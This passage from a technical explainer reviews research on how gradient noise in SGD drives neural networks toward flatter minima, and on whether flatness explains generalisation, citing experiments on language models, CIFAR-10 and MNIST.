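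Some of this geometry may come from the text itself. Wen, Li and colleagues analyse a toy language in which a city determines the probabilities of its residents' names, and the model has separate parameters for each city. At the best fit, the trace of the Hessian of a city's loss is

1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²,

where pⱼ is the probability of name j. The trace is 0.5 for a city with two equally common names, but only about 0.02 if one of the two names has a probability of 99%. Uncertain predictions therefore create steep directions, and nearly certain ones create flat directions. If a name is completely certain, the loss keeps falling as the parameters grow, so the valley floor never becomes level.

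### How strong is the force in a language model?

In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the noise-induced force in GPT-2 small, which also has 124 million parameters. They call this force entropic, by analogy with physical forces that come from random thermal motion. For plain SGD with isotropic noise, their formula for it is −(ησ²/4)(ln λ)′, the same as in the straight valley.

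A measurement by Liu, Liu and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the force that noise exerts along the river. They found that the final validation loss was about 3.145 plus 110 times the final learning rate, except at very low rates. At a rate of 0.0006, fluctuations therefore added about 0.066 to the loss. In a single normal direction of curvature λ, fluctuations of variance V raise the average loss by ½λV and produce the force −½λ′V, which equals the extra loss times −(ln λ)′. If every steep curvature doubled along some stretch of the river, the noise would therefore oppose the motion as strongly as a rise of 0.066 × ln 2, or about 0.046, in the valley floor. Such a force would be negligible early in training but could matter later, when the loss falls slowly.

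The same measurement gives an estimate of about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of all directions. The estimate assumes equal noise in every direction and replaces Adam, the optimiser used, with a simpler method that keeps only the sign of each gradient.

They also looked for the force by comparing runs at constant learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, all of which switched to 0.0006 at the end. For very small steps, the position along the river depends only on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The noise-induced force changes this because it grows with the learning rate. At the same sum, runs with a higher rate should be behind if the valley narrows downstream and ahead if it widens.

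The loss curves nearly coincided, with slightly lower losses at the smaller rates. Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that the valley narrows slightly, so the noise would have slowed the descent a little. Other finite-step effects could produce the same small difference. The runs covered only early training, and Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the force could matter more later if the valley gets steeper.

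### Escaping poor solutions with label noise

Image classifiers offer a more direct test of whether curvature falls, because they can fit every training example. Damian and colleagues started a ResNet-18 network from two solutions that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but generalised poorly. They reached the first by full-batch gradient descent, and it had a test accuracy of 76%. They reached the second by training the network on random labels and then on the true ones, and it had a test accuracy of 48%.

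They then trained both networks by SGD, flipping labels at random with probability 0.2. The trace of the Hessian fell and the test accuracy rose. The network that started at 76% reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the one that started at 48% came within one percentage point of it. Higher learning rates strengthened the effect, as the theory predicts. The experiment used no weight decay, which could otherwise have moved the parameters along Γ.

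However, random fluctuations may not account for the whole improvement. With cross-entropy loss, label flips also change the average gradient, as in the study of weak signals by Huang, Han and colleagues. A network that is nearly certain of every training label has a high loss on flipped labels, so the average gradient moves it away from its starting point. Training on the averaged labels, without random flips, would show how much of the improvement depends on the noise.

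### Late learning-rate decay

Keeping the learning rate high for longer can improve test results even after the training loss has levelled off. Ren, Ma and Ying (2024), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefits of Late Learning Rate Decay*, trained a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1. From pass 200 onwards, they started branches that continued for another 1,000 passes at 0.01. After about pass 500, when the training loss had settled, starting a branch later had little effect on its training loss but led to a lower test loss.

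This is what we would expect if the parameters drift along Γ while the learning rate is high. The loss curves alone do not show that curvature fell, so Ren and colleagues also analyse a solvable model,

f = ‖w‖^γ w · z,

where z is the input and the exponent γ, unrelated to the noise constant above, represents the depth of the network. The curvature across Γ grows with the length of w, so isotropic noise favours short weight vectors. They prove that, with high probability, SGD approaches the exact fit with the smallest norm after about 1/η² steps, in agreement with the general theory.

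They also point out that the usual explanation is incomplete, because flatness alone does not explain why the flat part of Γ should lie near the minimum of the test loss. In their model, the reason is that the shortest exact fit is often close to the best one. But this isn't true of every problem. In the sparse regression example, the exact fit with the smallest ℓ₂ norm kept almost all of the error.

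### Noise that persists in language models

A language model's gradient noise persists even without added label noise, because a text can continue in many ways. Even a model that gives every continuation its true probability gets different gradients from different examples. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, use the classical Bartlett identity to show that, for such a model, the noise covariance for a single example equals H.

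A model of a coin shows why. Let a be the logarithm of the predicted odds of heads and p the corresponding probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a is p − 1 after heads and p after tails. If p is the true probability, this gradient has mean zero and variance p(1 − p), which is also the second derivative of the average loss. With B examples per batch, minibatch noise therefore acts like label noise with δ² = 1/B, and the drift per step is

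−(η²/4B) ∇_Γ tr H.

This requires the model's probabilities to be exactly right, which Liu, Xie and colleagues considered computationally infeasible for real text. They therefore generated text from three known sources: a random grammar, a simple statistical model with hidden states, and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 tokens. They could generate as much text as they needed, so overfitting was not a concern.

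On the first two kinds of text, the trace of the Hessian kept falling after the pretraining loss had levelled off. This agrees with the theorem, but the theorem covers SGD and the experiments used AdamW. Adam's noise-induced drift reduces a different quantity, and weight decay can move the parameters along Γ much faster than noise does. The fall in the trace may therefore have little to do with noise.

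### Jumping between valleys

Flat solutions can also result from what happens before the network fits the data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD jumps between separate valleys early in training and then becomes confined to one.

They trained a network on MNIST and copied it at many points during training. They then ran full-batch gradient descent on each copy to take it down the valley it was in. They measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues of H. Copies made later in training ended at flatter solutions, generally with lower test loss.

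To find out when the jumps stopped, they compared the test images that each final network misclassified. Copies taken early in training often led to different mistakes, while all copies taken after a certain time, which they call the freezing time, led to similar ones. In most settings, freezing came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly. They repeated the experiment 20 times for each combination of learning rate (0.002 to 0.1) and batch size (10 to 500). Stronger noise delayed freezing and led to flatter final solutions.

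A model with two valleys of equal depth reproduces this behaviour. Noise is stronger in the sharper valley, so the parameters leave it more easily. As training proceeds, both valleys flatten, which weakens the noise, and the barrier between them rises. Jumps between the valleys become rarer and eventually stop. If the noise was strong, the parameters usually end up in the flatter valley.

These experiments do not fully separate jumps from a continuous drift. Wei and Schwab also ran noise-free descent from points along an SGD path and attributed the falling curvature to drift within one valley. A long enough drift, like a jump, would change which test images a network misclassifies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that independent runs ended at groups of solutions, with higher loss on the straight lines between groups. But Huang and Deng report that curved paths of almost zero loss connect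 the minima found by SGD, so these groups could be distant parts of the same Γ. Measuring the loss along curved paths between the endpoints of successive copies would better distinguish jumps from drift.

Both explanations may be correct at different stages of training. While the loss is still high, jumps could determine which valley the parameters end up in, and drift could then move them along that valley for as long as gradient noise remains.

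### Equal pretraining loss, unequal accuracy

Liu, Xie and colleagues also tested whether flatter solutions are more useful. They froze the pretrained language models and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations, for example to identify a symbol in the grammar that had generated the text. As the trace fell at nearly constant pretraining loss, the classifier's accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar text and 4.0 on the hidden-state text.

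Larger models did better too. On the grammar text, all models with more than 9 million parameters had almost the same pretraining loss, but as size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

In another comparison, they added a training objective that was meant to make the representations less useful without raising the pretraining loss. For a transformer with 235 million parameters, the results were:

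| Training | Pretraining loss | Trace of H | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.20 | 8.0 | 55.7% |
| With the harmful objective | 3.20 | 19.3 | 50.2% |

These comparisons show that pretraining loss does not determine how useful a model is, but they don't establish that curvature causes the differences in usefulness. Model size, training time and the harmful objective could each change the representations and the trace separately.

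Liu, Xie and colleagues do prove a link in one simple case. A small transformer has to fill in a missing bracket in a sequence with equal numbers of left and right brackets. It can do so with two neurons that compare the two counts, or with many random neurons whose contributions partly cancel. The cancellation raises the trace, so the flattest solution is the one that compares the counts. Its representation can also be used to measure the imbalance in arbitrary sequences, which the random solution has not learned to do.

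Damian and colleagues sketch a more general reason to expect the drift to improve generalisation. At an exact fit with square loss, the trace is the average squared length of the output gradient, and a known bound on the test error shrinks with this length. The sketch leaves out higher-order terms, and the bound also depends on the size of the parameters and on how confidently the network separates the classes, so a smaller trace doesn't guarantee a smaller test error.

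### Rescaling the weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known objection to any link between flatness and generalisation, which is that we can change the curvature without changing the function. Moving along the hyperbola uv = 1 does this, and so does multiplying the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor. Any good solution with such a neuron active therefore has arbitrarily sharp copies that generalise equally well.

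This rules out using the curvature at a single parameter setting to measure how well a function generalises. The problem is smaller for the endpoint of label-noise drift, because the drift also moves the parameters along the rescaling directions. The relevant quantity there is the smallest trace among all settings that represent the same function. In the diagonal linear network, this is four times the weighted ℓ₁ norm, which rescaling the parameters does not change.

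Flatness measured during training can increase because weights move between layers without changing the function. Yang, Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the increase during full-batch descent to this movement. They argue that it affects all copies similarly, so it doesn't explain why later copies end at flatter solutions.

Another reply is to account for the size of the weights when measuring sharpness. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested such measures on modern image and language models. Sharpness correlated only weakly with test performance and often reflected training settings such as the learning rate. On data that differed from the training data, sharper solutions sometimes did better.

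Sharpness correlates only weakly with generalisation across networks trained in different ways, so in general we can't tell which of two networks will generalise better by comparing their sharpness. Sharpness could still have a causal effect that other differences in training mask. Changing the learning rate, for example, can alter curvature and test performance through separate mechanisms.

### Flat solutions that generalise badly

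The exact fit with the smallest trace can generalise poorly. In the diagonal network trained on a single example, label noise moved the weights from about (0.39, 0.80) to (2, 0). Suppose the true weights are (0, 1), so that the first input, which the drift favours, is irrelevant. For new inputs with independent entries of mean zero and variance 1, the drift then raises the expected squared error from about 0.19 to 5.

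Wen, Li and Ma found similar failures in two-layer ReLU networks, in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023). Depending on the data and on details of the architecture, either all of the flattest solutions generalised or some of them merely memorised the training data. In the second case, algorithms that reduce sharpness could end at a solution that memorised.

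They also found a case in which such bad solutions existed but the algorithms still reached good ones. The bad solutions were equally flat, so flatness alone cannot explain this success, and the path that training takes must also have mattered.

### Good results without gradient noise

Networks can also generalise well without any gradient noise. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 using the full dataset at every step. With careful tuning and an explicit penalty on the size of the gradient, they reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. Without such changes, full-batch training can do much worse, as with Damian and colleagues' solution, which had 76% test accuracy.

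This shows that noise is unnecessary for good test results, but it is weaker evidence about flatness. The penalty imitates a known effect of SGD, and full-batch gradient descent can also lower the curvature by oscillating across the valley. A network trained this way may therefore be flat even though its training was not random.

In the MNIST experiments of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, stronger noise led to much flatter solutions, but test accuracy varied only weakly across the whole range of learning rates and batch sizes. Accuracy improved most clearly in the best of the 20 runs at each setting. Most networks do well on MNIST, so there was little room for flatness to improve accuracy.
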